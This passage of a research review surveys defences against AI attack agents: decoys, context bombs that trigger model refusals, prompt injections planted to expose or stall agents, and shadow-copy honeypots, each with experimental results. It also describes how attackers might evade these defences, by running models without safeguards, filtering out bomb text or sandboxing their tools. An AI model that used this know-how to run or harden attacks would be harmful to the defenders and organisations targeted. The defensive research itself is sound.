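When the greeting contained a request to stop, the agents typically remarked that it was odd and attacked another service. The warning made GPT-4o ignore the direct command in all three runs, but it still ran the fake tool every time. Llama followed direct commands even after the warning. It ran the fake tool less often because it tended to read the code first and then run out of steps. With a higher step limit, it might have run the tool.

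Three runs per model are too few to rank the models, but the gap between appeals and commands is much too large to be chance. Heckel had also tried long passages saying that the attack was immoral and illegal, and the agents ignored those too. None of the three models refused to carry out attacks in the first place. Heckel concluded that defenders should not rely on triggering a model's safeguards, partly because attackers can remove the safeguards from models they download.

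### Context bombs

Two years later, the decoy company Tracebit did get safeguards to stop attacks, using text about subjects other than hacking. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes short texts, hidden in decoys, that are meant to trigger a refusal when the agent reads them, even if it doesn't obey them.

Suppose an agent has broken into a company's cloud account and is going through its stored passwords and keys. One is a decoy that contains a context bomb. When the agent reads it, the harness adds the text to the agent's record and sends it to the model, and either the model refuses to continue or its provider blocks the request. The text stays in the record, which probably explains why a single decoy can end the attack. Reading the decoy also alerts the defender.

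Tracebit mostly avoided texts about hacking, because an agent that has reached the decoy has already shown that its model will help with hacking. Texts about dangerous biology stopped the leading Western models. Texts in Chinese on politically sensitive topics often stopped Chinese models running on Chinese providers' services. Adding standard prompt-injection wording often made the texts more effective.

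Many texts that caused a refusal when the model read them alone failed to cause one in the middle of an attack, when the model was also reading tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Tracebit therefore screened candidate texts on agents doing routine administration in a small simulated account, and the main test included only the texts that passed.

For that test, Tracebit built an AWS account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack routes. Each agent started with a key with few privileges and instructions to do as much as possible without destroying anything. Two of the models were Western, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and three were Chinese, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek 4 Pro and GLM 5.2. Tracebit scored 152 runs, some in a clean account and the rest in an account that was identical except for one context bomb.

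| Average across the five models | Clean account | With one context bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Gained administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| Completed at least one attack route | 91% | 15% |
| Routes completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

Opus gained administrator access in 93% of runs in the clean account and in none of the runs with the bomb. GLM's rate fell from 64% to 6%. The share of runs in which the agent completed any attack route fell from 90% to zero for Gemini, from 100% to 13% for DeepSeek and from 80% to 22% for Kimi. Agents that made some progress before they read the bomb mostly managed only the less serious attacks. Every agent that completed a route also set off an alert.

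Tracebit sells these decoys and has added context bombs to its product, so an independent repetition would be valuable. The test included only about 15 runs per model in each type of account. The clean account contained no decoys, so the test does not compare a context bomb with an ordinary fake password. An ordinary decoy would probably have had a much smaller effect, since Tracebit says agents do not stay distracted for long.

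The choice of models also limits what the tests show. Opus ran under an exception that Anthropic grants for security work. Tracebit could not test Anthropic's Fable, whose safeguards blocked the experiment, and had not yet managed to test OpenAI's models reliably.

Context bombs can also stop a company's own AI agents. To reduce this risk, Tracebit suggests using texts that affect models from vendors the company doesn't use. It also argues that a maintenance agent looking for a specific password is less likely to open a decoy than an intruder that reads everything.

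### Attackers whose models do not refuse

A month later, the security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) that context bombs work only on agents with safeguards, and that more attackers will run models without safeguards on their own machines. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* also noted that Tracebit had not tested models with their safeguards removed.

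Some attackers may not need to alter the model. In Tracebit's illustration of a stopped DeepSeek run, the error appears to come from the provider's service. Attackers who run the same model on their own hardware avoid such a filter, though the hardware is expensive and a hosted model is more convenient.

One reader replied to Schneier that models without safeguards might be easier to subvert, for example by getting them to reveal their own secrets. This is somewhat plausible, because refusing a forbidden subject and ignoring a planted instruction are different abilities, and removing the first does not improve the second. In Heckel's tests, Llama and Mistral attacked without objection and followed direct commands in all six runs in which they had been warned. The tests show that a model can attack without objection and still be easy to steer. They don't show that removing safeguards makes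 a model easier to steer, because both were 2024 models with their safeguards still in place.

Another reader expected attackers to notice the stopped runs in their logs and filter out the text responsible. Filtering would also work for models with safeguards, at least until defenders changed the text. Tracebit expects attackers to adapt too.

### Newer models notice the message

Some developers of defensive prompt injection have since tested it on newer models. Dario Pasquini and Giuseppe Ateniese had worked on Mantis, and the researcher known as Reworr had helped run a public honeypot that used prompt injection to expose AI agents. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) studies how to identify the model behind an attack. It compares a prompt injection with a less conspicuous way of getting an agent to name its model.

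The researchers set a trap, a fake server that offered valuable keys through MCP, a standard way of connecting AI agents to tools. One version required any program that connected to name the model it used, as if this were a normal part of the protocol. The researchers call this requirement a gate. Two other versions used a prompt injection to ask for the model's name, and one of those addressed the agent as Mixtral, an older model. A fourth version had neither a gate nor an injection. Claude Opus 5, GLM 5.3, GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash each attacked every version three times, for a total of 60 runs.

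The gate obtained the correct name in 14 of 15 runs, while the injections obtained it in none of 30. The agents sent 27 replies to the address given in the injections, but these were empty or contained a made-up name or "Mixtral".

Every agent that met an injection identified it as one during the attack. The researchers then excluded injection runs in which the agent had come across the laboratory's own name for the machine, which contained the word "trap". In 12 of the remaining 21 runs, the agent later called the server a honeypot or a trap. It told its operator but kept attacking. One agent's report also warned other agents. By contrast, no agent treated the gate's question as hostile during the attack.

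An injection that the agent reports to its operator can be worse for the defender than one that has no effect. The agent might otherwise have kept revealing its methods, and the report gives the operator a reason to leave, avoid the server next time and look for similar text elsewhere. Mantis hides its messages from people, but that helps little if the agent describes them in its report.

The comparison is limited because the researchers took the injection's wording from AgentDojo, a published set of tests, and changed only the request. Model developers may well have trained against that wording. The Mantis team had found that messages worked better when they fitted the agent's goal, so a more carefully written injection might have done better. Pasquini and colleagues argue that improving an injection for this purpose would turn it into something like their gate, a request that belongs to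 the protocol and contains no instruction to the model. They invented the gate, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but a score of 14 out of 15 against none out of 30 is hard to dismiss.

*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports broadly consistent results. It tested common types of fixed trap on six models, and on average the traps affected fewer than four of an agent's 20 steps. That average covers several kinds of trap, so it does not measure how well prompt injection worked by itself.

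Models still differ in how well they resist planted instructions. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested agents with a planted request for their API key that looked like part of the attack, much as Mantis's messages had. Agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 recognised the request as an attempt to steal the key, while some agents on DeepSeek V4 models handed it over. But a cheap model is not necessarily easy to fool, since DeepSeek V4 Flash also spotted the injections in the *Say Shibboleth* test.

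The 2024 success rates, measured on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and models of similar age, therefore no longer show how often a planted instruction will stop an attack. The 2026 comparison tested only requests for a name, so it gives no new rate for tarpits or counterattacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, according to Help Net Security. Even if that is right, a defender can't assume that any particular message will work on the next model.

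Context bombs may work better than other planted instructions against models that notice planted text, since recognising a bomb does not help an agent whose provider has already blocked the request. They can still reveal the decoy, because an operator who investigates why the agent stopped will find strange text about biology or Chinese politics in a password store.

*Optional Traps* (2026) avoided the problem by using ordinary fake assets and a decoy credential instead of hidden instructions, so that its defence would not depend on how a particular model responds to prompts.

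## Laboratory tests of decoys without planted instructions

An ordinary decoy contains no planted instruction for the attacking model to detect. A fake password looks like the real ones the agent is looking for, and if the agent ignored every password, it would miss the real ones too.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) compared plain false information with the same information wrapped in standard prompt-injection wording. The wrapping helped in a few cases, such as when the aim was to change the agent's objectives, but more often it made the material less effective because the model or its provider noticed an attempt at manipulation. The paper also tested its most effective techniques on GPT-4o with two common protections against prompt injection. The success rate of the wrapped material fell from 70% to 61% or 56%, depending on the protection, while that of the plain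 material rose from 63% to 70% or 72%.

### Hiding, luring and trapping

An earlier version of this work, *The Best Defense is a Good Offense* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2024), named four weaknesses of attacking models: biases from their training data, trust in what they read, limited memory, and a habit of following one lead to its end before trying another. It listed 28 techniques for exploiting them and reported success rates of up to 90%. By 2025 the researchers had reduced the list to 15 techniques, only one of which needs prompt injection. They also released CHeaT, a free tool that plants the material in a system's existing files.

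Cloaking techniques hide real assets. For example, a defender can plant a log entry listing every known flaw as fixed, and an agent that trusts the entry stops looking. The researchers found that agents remembered such information even when it appeared somewhere irrelevant, such as in a web page's code. A false version number exploits training bias as well as trust. Training data includes a great deal about a few famous vulnerabilities, so a version number associated with one of them can send an agent after a flaw that doesn't exist.

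Honey techniques use fake links and credentials to reveal that an agent is present. Agents followed one link even though its address described it as a trap. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also made honeytokens that distinguish models from people. They added unusual characters to a password so that a person copying it from the screen and a model reading the raw text would produce different versions. The version someone later tries to use suggests whether a person or a model read the password. Some characters worked on all four models tested.

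Trap techniques stall the agent or overload its memory. The researchers planted three files that referred to each other in a circle, each promising credentials. GPT-4o identified the loop but followed it again to check for anything it had missed. It began to hallucinate hidden files after three rounds and hidden credentials after eight. In another test, PentestGPT, a penetration-testing assistant, found a folder with an enticing name that contained 250 nested folders. It reached the innermost folder in all 20 trials.

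A larger memory doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave PentestGPT a task list with one obviously valuable entry, a login with verified credentials, and then added irrelevant tasks. After about 60 additions, the agent chose the valuable task only about 20% of the time, even though the whole list still fit in its memory. The list was around 10,000 tokens long, and every model could read at least 128,000.

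ARTEX may be harder to stall this way, because if one of its workers gets lost in a maze, the others can carry on.

### The test on 11 machines

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues first tested single steps of an attack. They planted 249 pieces of text in 17 kinds of material that an attacker might read, and gave the altered material to three attack agents running on four models. The average success rate ranged from 55% to 68% across the models. For most techniques, however, a test counted as a success if the false information entered the agent's notes, even if the agent did not act on it.

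The full attacks are better evidence. A hacking-contest team supplied 11 practice machines, and PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attacked each one three times without the defence and three times with it. For the defence, the researchers planted ten items on each machine, chosen at random from their most effective combinations of technique and location. The agent never broke in during the 33 defended runs, which is the basis for the paper's claim of 100% protection.

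Without the defence, the agent broke in during 14 of 33 runs, so the difference between defended and undefended runs is far too large to be chance. But it never broke into four of the machines, even without the defence. The researchers separately scored the later stage of the attack, gaining full control, and the agent also failed that stage on three of those four machines when they were undefended. So only eight machines provide evidence that the defence prevented anything. A second agent, HackingBuddyGPT, gained full control of three machines without the defence and none with it.

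The researchers attribute the result mainly to fake vulnerabilities, credentials and web addresses that filled the agent's task list. The test can't confirm this, because each machine contained a random mixture of techniques. The researchers also assumed that no person would step in to rescue a stalled agent.

The researchers then built eight versions of the agent, each prepared for the defence in a different way. An unprepared agent on GPT-4o fell for planted material 84% of the time. The two most cautious versions fell for it about 1% of the time or less, but they also rejected at least 94% of harmless material, which would leave them little to use in an attack. A version that combined several detectors fell for 14% of the planted items and rejected 25% of the harmless ones. If each encounter is independent, this version has a 78% chance of falling for at least one of ten planted items.

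Ayzenshteyn and colleagues conclude that none of these preparations was practical for an attacker. Their results for other models are less reassuring for defenders, because one prepared version on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell for 49% of the planted items while rejecting only 8% of the harmless ones.

### Twenty-one models and a questionnaire

In June 2026, Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3 tested newer models in *Honeyquest for LLMs*, which the company summarised in a whitepaper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026). The models took decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human testers. Both figures come from a questionnaire, not from attacks on real systems.

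Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024) originally designed the questionnaire in *Honeyquest* for people. Each item shows text that an intruder might see, such as a list of files or a web server's response. Participants mark lines they would exploit and lines they would avoid as traps. Of the 174 items, 80 are neutral, 23 contain a real weakness and 71 contain a trap. A participant falls for a trap by marking a planted line for exploitation.

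The 37% figure for humans comes from 35 security professionals and 12 players of hacking contests, who knew that some items contained traps. Most did not finish the questionnaire. They gave 3,669 answers, and the 37% is a share of the 1,561 answers to items with traps.

Horizon3 reports 10,962 answers from its 21 models, the number it would get if each model answered all 174 items three times. Only 71 of the items contain traps, so the 78.5% applies to roughly 4,500 answers. The whitepaper also states that every model fell for traps more often than the best human attackers, but the 37% is an average for all 47 people, some of whom may have done much better or worse.

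The models also marked 77.6% of the real weaknesses, almost the same as their rate for traps, while people marked 44% of the real weaknesses. Wrong marks carried no penalty, so a model could score highly on both measures by marking every promising line. The study is good evidence that decoys attract models, but an agent that had limited time or expected to be caught might be more selective.

Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, later told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that AI clicks on decoys 92% of the time. In the study, only the four most susceptible models had that rate: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. The rate for the least susceptible, Kimi K2 Thinking, was 61%. Antani compared the highest rate among the models with the average for people, which made the gap between AI and people look larger than the study found.

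Horizon3, which sponsored that interview, has a commercial interest in public concern about AI attackers. It sells NodeZero, a system that attacks customers' networks with their permission to find weaknesses, and it promotes the study on the same website. The company raised US$250 million in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. However, Antani also told reporters that a capable attacker may recognise a decoy.

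The whitepaper argues that more capable models are no better at resisting traps. Within two model families, however, newer versions resisted them better. Claude Opus's rate fell from 92% in version 4.6 to 77% in 4.7 and 73% in 4.8, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT fell from 82% in version 5.4 to 72% in 5.5. All of these rates are still about twice the human average, but the declines suggest that the 78.5% figure could soon be out of date.

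### Why a suspicious model still attacks

Horizon3's researchers also measured the recognition–action gap. When a model's written reasoning mentioned a possible trap, the model still fell for it 73.4% of the time and avoided it only 20% of the time. Models that mentioned traps more often were not noticeably better at avoiding them. Across all 21 models, the correlation between mentioning traps and falling for them was only 0.08. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in only 10% and fell for 68%.

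The whitepaper's examples suggest that part of the gap may arise because models fail to recognise some traps. Kimi K2.5 dismissed two lines as bait, then marked a third without recognising that it was also a trap. If the 73.4% includes cases like this, it overstates how often models attack lines they suspect. Claude Opus 4.7 is a clearer case of attacking a suspected trap, because it wondered whether a very old version number was bait and marked it anyway. Even that choice was not absurd, since Kahlhofer and colleagues use the same version number elsewhere as an example of a real weakness.

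Kahlhofer and colleagues acknowledge that the text of an item often isn't enough to tell a trap from a real weakness. A model that considers a line suspicious but possibly valuable therefore does best by marking it, as long as mistakes carry no penalty. The honeypot game involves the same bet, but with a penalty for being caught. Training on material from hacking contests, where an obvious weakness is often the intended way in, probably strengthens the tendency to mark such lines.

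A written warning also has no effect unless a later step acts on it. The model may treat the warning as one more observation and go back to following its instruction to find targets. In a harness with several agents, a different agent may decide what to do next.

The questionnaire could not test these explanations in a working agent. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out that each model answered a single fixed prompt with no tools or memory, and that the items covered only the search for a way in. Some working agents make similar mistakes. In the tests by Roh and colleagues, for example, ARTEX reported planted secrets as genuine. But hrbrmstr also notes that the questionnaire results conflict with a live test by Tracebit, in which a simple warning about decoys sharply reduced the agents' success. *Rouxii* (2026) adapts the questionnaire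 to an attacking agent, which is asked for its next action both with and without such a warning.

### Separating decoys from repairs

A decoy can alert defenders to an attacker without distracting the attacker from real weaknesses. In Kahlhofer and colleagues' study, people were 22% less likely to mark a real weakness when a trap appeared beside it. Horizon3 found no significant effect of this kind in models, which tended to mark both the trap and the real weakness.

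A defender might also get the same protection by fixing the weakness. *Optional Traps*, by the independent researcher Raditio Ghifiardi, tested this by comparing two systems with the same repairs, only one of which had decoys.

The target was a small imitation of a records service, with a debugging page that leaked the real key needed to export the records. In a first trial, Ghifiardi added decoys elsewhere, including a backup file with a fake key. The attacking agent, running on a small model with 9.7 billion parameters, ignored all of them. It read the leaked key and exported the records in six requests. The trial had only one session in each of two decoy set-ups, too few to estimate how often agents ignore decoys, but it shows that an agent with a working route may have no reason to look at anything else.

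Ghifiardi therefore moved the bait to the debugging page itself. *Optional Traps* reports that an agent running on an even smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, attacked each of three versions of the service 20 times.

| Debugging page | Records exported | Attacker blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Contains a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

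The agent succeeded in all 20 sessions with the leak and failed in all 20 matching sessions with the decoy. If the defence made no difference, the chance of all 20 pairs differing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)^20, or about two in a million. But removing the page stopped just as many attacks, so the decoy added no measurable prevention. Ghifiardi would have missed this by testing only the leak and the decoy. The decoy did help detect attacks, because any attempt to use the fake key identified the client that sent it, and the service then blocked that client. In the one decoy session without a block, the agent read the decoy page but tried a different, invalid key and then ran out of turns.

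The null result shows little about decoys in general, because removing the page had already reduced the attacker's success to zero and the decoy could not lower it further. Companies rarely know all their weaknesses, so a decoy might still help where some remain open. The agent was also weak and knew in advance where the debugging page and the records were. Even with no successes in 20 sessions, the true success rate could be as high as 16%.

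For *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), Tracebit tested decoys in a system whose weaknesses stayed open. Agents running on seven models attacked an AWS account with nine possible objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. With only Tracebit's standard decoys in place, agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs. After Tracebit added nine kinds of lure, they reached at least one in 13 of 70 runs.

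The real weaknesses were the same in both cases, so the lures must account for most of that difference. One lure was a fake security report that described the real targets as decoys. On four of the models, this report alone cut the runs that reached an objective from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. It works like CHeaT's cloaking, by persuading the agent that a real asset is not worth attacking.

Other lures slowed attacks but usually didn't stop them. When Tracebit gave the model GLM 5.3 encrypted files to crack, its average time to a first objective rose from 4 minutes to 31, but it still reached an objective in all ten runs. With all nine lures present, the average run by OpenAI's Astra lasted 81 minutes instead of 9, but Astra still reached an objective in eight of ten runs. One of the nine was designed to persuade the agent to disclose its access and intentions, so that result doesn't come entirely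 from ordinary fake assets. Tracebit, which plans to sell these techniques, says more capable models were harder to deceive.

These results are consistent with each other if decoys prevent little when the defender can fix the weakness, and prevent more when the weakness remains and the decoy changes which target the agent chooses. An ordinary decoy that the agent only touches warns the defender, who still has to act on the warning.

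### From an alert to a block

An alert does little good if the agent finishes before anyone reads it. *Optional Traps* also describes how a service can automatically withdraw an attacker's access, which Ghifiardi calls alert-driven revocation.

When a client tries to log in to a fake login service, the decoy sends an alert to a small program. The program checks where the alert came from, removes the submitted password, adds a digital signature and passes the alert to the gateway, the server that controls access to the records. The gateway checks the signature and rejects any alert that is more than 30 seconds old or that it has already received. Without these checks, an attacker could forge alerts to lock out legitimate users. If the alert is valid, the gateway blocks that client for 15 minutes.

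Ghifiardi tested this on Google Cloud and gave the attacking client a valid key. The gateway accepted the key before the client touched the decoy and refused it afterwards. The first refusal came no more than 303 milliseconds after the fake login began, while another client using the service completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single run without heavy traffic, so it shows that the method can work quickly but not how quickly it usually would.

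The gateway blocked the client but left the key valid. In this test it identified the client by its network address, which is a weak basis for a block because several innocent users may share an address and ARTEX can retry from a different one. A service could make those retries fail by also cancelling the key, provided it knew which key the attacker held.

Ghifiardi's last experiments used groups of attacking agents and one legitimate agent. In one, the gateway blocked three of five attackers between 39 and 59 seconds after they received the decoy key, without affecting the others. No records left the system, but this was not entirely because of the decoy, since every export request went to an address that didn't exist.

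In another, the legitimate agent also used the decoy. Its instructions already contained the correct key, but it visited the debugging page, chose the key that appeared to have leaked and lost its access. Defenders usually assume that anyone who uses a decoy is an intruder, but this becomes less safe as companies give more routine work to AI agents. Ghifiardi therefore recommends blocks that are narrow and easy to reverse.

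## Laboratory tests of deception that responds to the attack

An agent that recognizes a fixed decoy can go back to the real target. Three systems from 2026 try to prevent this by changing what the agent sees during the attack. AgentSnare generates more of a fake computer as the agent explores it, and AgentTrap gives the agent increasingly promising false results. Both leave the real target within reach and depend on the agent choosing the bait. The "Gingerbread House" system instead moves a confirmed attacker to a shadow copy of the application and cuts off its access to the real one. In tests, AgentTrap prevented few real compromises, while the other two systems prevented most or all of them.

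### A fake computer that grows

Wang and colleagues designed AgentSnare to give an agent something new to find for as long as it keeps looking. A proxy server in front of the real web application advertises a fake maintenance login in places that penetration testers routinely check. The proxy doesn't change how the application handles requests, so any real vulnerability stays open.

The login leads to an imitation operating system. Suppose the agent tries to read a settings file that doesn't exist yet. A small language model writes the file, perhaps including the address of an internal database and a password for it, and lists the facts that must stay true from then on. Ordinary software checks that the file fits the command, agrees with everything the agent has already seen and leaks no real secrets, then adds the facts to a permanent record. If the agent reads the file again, the software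 answers from the record without using the model. The software also limits what can appear next, so a settings file can lead to a database but not to an unrelated way of gaining administrator rights.

The researchers trained the small model on simulated attacks. At each step, a larger model proposed three possible responses, and for each response the simulator generated four possible next moves by the attacker. For the training data, the researchers kept the response that most often led the attacker to continue exploring.

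Wang and colleagues drew 15 web applications at random from CVE-Bench, a collection of working applications with real, published vulnerabilities and an automatic grader. PentestGPT attacked them running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. Each model had three attempts at each application under every interactive defence, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt. In the table, a model-application pair counts as exploited if at least one attempt succeeded.

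| Defence | Share of tool calls spent on the decoy | Exploited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29 of 60 |
| 13 fixed decoys | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie, with scripted replies | 16% | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd, with replies from a language model | 28% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 50% | 0 of 60 |

Cowrie, HoneyLLMd and AgentSnare had the same entrance, so the differences in their results come from what the agents found inside. Under AgentSnare, the agents still directed some of their actions at the real application, but none of those attacks worked. This may be more because the decoy convinced the agents they had succeeded than because it took up their time. Of the agents' 724 claims to have finished the task, 648 relied on evidence from the decoy. GPT-5.4 made only 38% of its calls in the decoy, but 97% of its claims relied on what it found there.

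The fixed decoys did not change the number of exploited pairs. Agents ignored eight of the 13 and spent only one or two actions on each of the others. In the CHeaT experiment, by contrast, no attack succeeded against similar material. The difference may be due to newer models, to how Wang and colleagues adapted the techniques, or both. They moved many of the techniques from files on a machine into hidden comments in web pages.

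The researchers also attacked reduced versions of AgentSnare with another model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which exploited six of the 15 applications when they had no defence. It exploited none when the full system defended them and three when the small model had no special training. When a stronger general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote the replies without the permanent record, the attacker exploited four. Adding the record reduced that to one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a stronger model can't make up for inconsistent replies.

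AgentSnare was also tested against Rouxii, the attacking agent that looks for signs of honeypots. Running on GPT-5.4, Rouxii exploited three applications when there was no defence, one with HoneyLLMd and none with AgentSnare. It was more careful than the ordinary agent about what it submitted, and 78% of its claims rested on decoy evidence, compared with 97% of the ordinary agent's. But it used about as many of its calls on the decoy. Three exploitable applications are too few to show that AgentSnare would protect the real target from a wary attacker.

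### False feedback that escalates

AgentTrap, by Wang, Yu and Sun, places fake addresses beside the real application. Ordinary users have no reason to visit them, but an agent that scans the site can find them. A language model writes the replies to requests for these addresses, using the agent's earlier requests and the real application's current state to keep them consistent.

AgentTrap's early replies contain only faint signs of a weakness, because one visit may be routine scanning. If the agent returns with more targeted attacks, the signs become stronger. Once the agent seems committed, AgentTrap claims that privileged access requires an API key. If the agent fetches a key from its own machine and submits it, the defender captures one of the attacker's credentials.

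The researchers built a web application with a real flaw that let attackers run database commands, and put the honeypot at a separate address. They tested eight publicly available attack agents on two models each, with three runs per pair, for a total of 48 runs for each defence.

| Defence | Real compromises | Captured keys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 48 | – |
| Fixed false reply | 44 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
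| Changing replies, key request after three exchanges | 43 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| AgentTrap | 38 of 48 | 9 of 48 |

AgentTrap cut the rate of real compromise from 95.8% to 79.2% and captured a key in 18.8% of runs. Most of the effect came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent. Their real compromises fell from 11 of 12 runs to 5, and all nine captured keys came from them. The other six agents compromised the target in 33 of 36 runs, compared with 35 without a defence. AgentTrap's lead over the version that asked for a key after three exchanges is small enough to be chance.

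Agents also sometimes gave up the key and still compromised the target. Running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, CAI and PentestAgent gave up the key in all six runs and never compromised the real application. On the more capable V4 Pro, they gave it up in three of six runs and compromised the application in five, so they did both in at least two runs.

The trap failed against AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT because they ran on Claude models that recognised the request for a key as a trick. It failed against Strix because the harness runs attack tools in a sandbox that can't reach the process holding the key, so even a completely deceived model could not have sent it. CAI instructs its model to check responses for malicious content, but this was not enough to stop the model from submitting the key when the request looked like an ordinary part of the exploit.

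No agent ran on both Claude and DeepSeek models, so the test can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. But the harness clearly mattered, because V4 Flash revealed the key in two harnesses but not in three others. An operator could therefore defeat this trap by copying Strix's arrangement, without paying for a better model. The version of ARTEX that NebuSec tested did not use that arrangement.

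AgentTrap may have prevented less than AgentSnare partly because its target was easier. Agents that succeed in 46 of 48 runs have time to follow some bait and still find the real flaw. On AgentSnare's applications, the attacking models succeeded in fewer than half of the pairs even with three attempts and no defence.

### From shadow honeypots to the Gingerbread House

A defender can avoid depending on the attacker's preferences by moving the attacker elsewhere. Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots*, built a web server with two versions of its code. Detectors sent suspicious requests to the slower one, which had extra checks for memory errors. If a request was an attack, the system undid its effects and blocked later attempts. Users who sent harmless requests got the normal page after a slight delay.

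The honey-patch, a technique from 2014, responds to attacks on flaws that the owner has already fixed. It moves the attacker to an unpatched decoy, where the exploit works but the attacker finds only false information. An ordinary patch makes the exploit fail, so the attacker learns to try something else.

Roh and colleagues designed the Gingerbread House to protect against flaws that the defender doesn't know about. It needs the application's source code, but not a patch or a separately trained detector.

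Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an analyst and a designer, plan the defence before any attack. The analyst reads the code, settings and database structure and sends test requests to a private copy of the application. It has no web access, and nobody tells it which vulnerability the application contains. It lists up to ten places where an attack seems most likely. The designer uses this list to write decoy pages, fake services, hints that lead to them, honeytokens and detection rules. Automatic checks then reject any decoy whose address exists on the real application, and any plan that changes how the real application behaves. Planning typically cost a little over $2 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes.

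During an attack, a router puts each client in one of three states:

- **Normal.** The client's requests go to the real application.
- **Suspect.** The client has sent something that looks like an attack, or has asked for many pages that don't exist. Its requests still go to the real application.
- **Confirmed.** The client has used a honeytoken, opened a decoy or attacked one of the places on the analyst's list. That request and every new one after it go to the shadow copy.

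A client can never move back to an earlier state. The shadow copy runs in separate containers with its own network, storage and fake secret. The router is ordinary code, so the defender doesn't pay for a language model during the attack.

Suppose the analyst has listed the password-reset form on the customer portal from earlier as a likely target. An agent reads the login page and is treated as a normal client. It then tries a database attack on the search box, which makes it a suspect, but the attack still reaches the real portal and succeeds if the search box is vulnerable. When the agent attacks the reset form, the router confirms it as an attacker and sends the request to the copy, so if the form is vulnerable, the agent breaks into the copy instead of the real portal.

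### Three arms and three experiments

Roh and colleagues compared three conditions: no defence, the static plan described above, and an augmented version of that plan. In the augmented version, a language model places new lures on the shadow copy during the attack, and the router has extra rules for confirming clients sooner. One of these rules acts when a reply from the real application is about to reveal the secret.

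Claude Opus 4.8 attacked the 40 critical applications in CVE-Bench, which the researchers had also used to develop the defence. ARTEX, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash inside a sealed network, attacked the same 40 and then 20 more that the researchers had assembled for the study but had not used to develop the defence. The attackers knew the target's address and eight results that would count as success, such as reading a secret file or running code. They didn't know the vulnerability or whether there was a honeypot.

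| Real compromises | No defence | Static plan | Augmented version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 applications | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, same 40 applications | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new applications | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Some applications are much easier to break into than others, so the researchers compared the arms one application at a time. Opus 4.8 compromised 22 applications only without a defence and one only with the static plan. The other 17 had the same result both times and give no evidence either way. If the static plan made no difference, each of the 23 applications with different results would be equally likely to fall on either side. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 1 would then be:

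2 × (1 + 23) / 2^23

The chance of this is about six in a million. For ARTEX, the split was 15 to 0 on both sets of applications, which has a chance of about six in 100,000.

Each application had only one counted run per arm, and agents vary from run to run, so a repeat would probably give somewhat different totals. ARTEX also kept its records between tasks, so in 22 of 176 runs it received notes from an earlier attack on the same vulnerability. Leaving out the affected applications reduced the splits to 13 to 0 and 11 to 0, which are still far too uneven to be chance.

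The five compromises by Opus 4.8 deserve as much attention as ARTEX's zeros. Opus was the more successful attacker when there was no defence, and it got past the static plan on the applications the researchers had designed that plan for.

### What zero out of 31 means

The 0 of 40 result for ARTEX includes only 31 valid runs. One application never started, the set-up of another failed, and the researchers excluded seven runs in which ARTEX had used a web tool. ARTEX had not compromised the target in any of those seven.

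Zero compromises in 31 runs doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If ARTEX had a chance p of success in each run, and the runs were independent, the chance of no successes at all would be:

(1 − p)^31

With a true rate of 5%, ARTEX would fail 31 times in a row about 20% of the time, so the result is quite compatible with that rate. With a true rate of 10%, it would happen about 4% of the time. A two-sided 95% confidence interval extends to the rate at which the chance drops to 2.5%:

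p = 1 − 0.025^(1/31) ≈ 11.2%

Even this limit slightly favours the defence, because the 31 runs include applications that ARTEX couldn't break into even without the defence. Only 15 of the runs were on applications that ARTEX had compromised when they were undefended, and for those 15 the limit is about 22%. Adding the 15 such applications from the new set lowers the limit to 11.6%.

A faulty grader could also produce a string of zeros. To check for this, the researchers started 20 of the applications afresh and submitted the real secret. The grader accepted it every time.

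### Exploits that worked on the copy

Roh and colleagues ran the same grader on the shadow copy and found that many of ARTEX's attacks had worked there. With the static plan, ARTEX broke into the copies of 14 of the 40 CVE-Bench applications and 12 of the 20 new ones. With the augmented version, it broke into the copies of 21 and 14 respectively. Without a defence, it had broken into 20 and 15 of the real applications.

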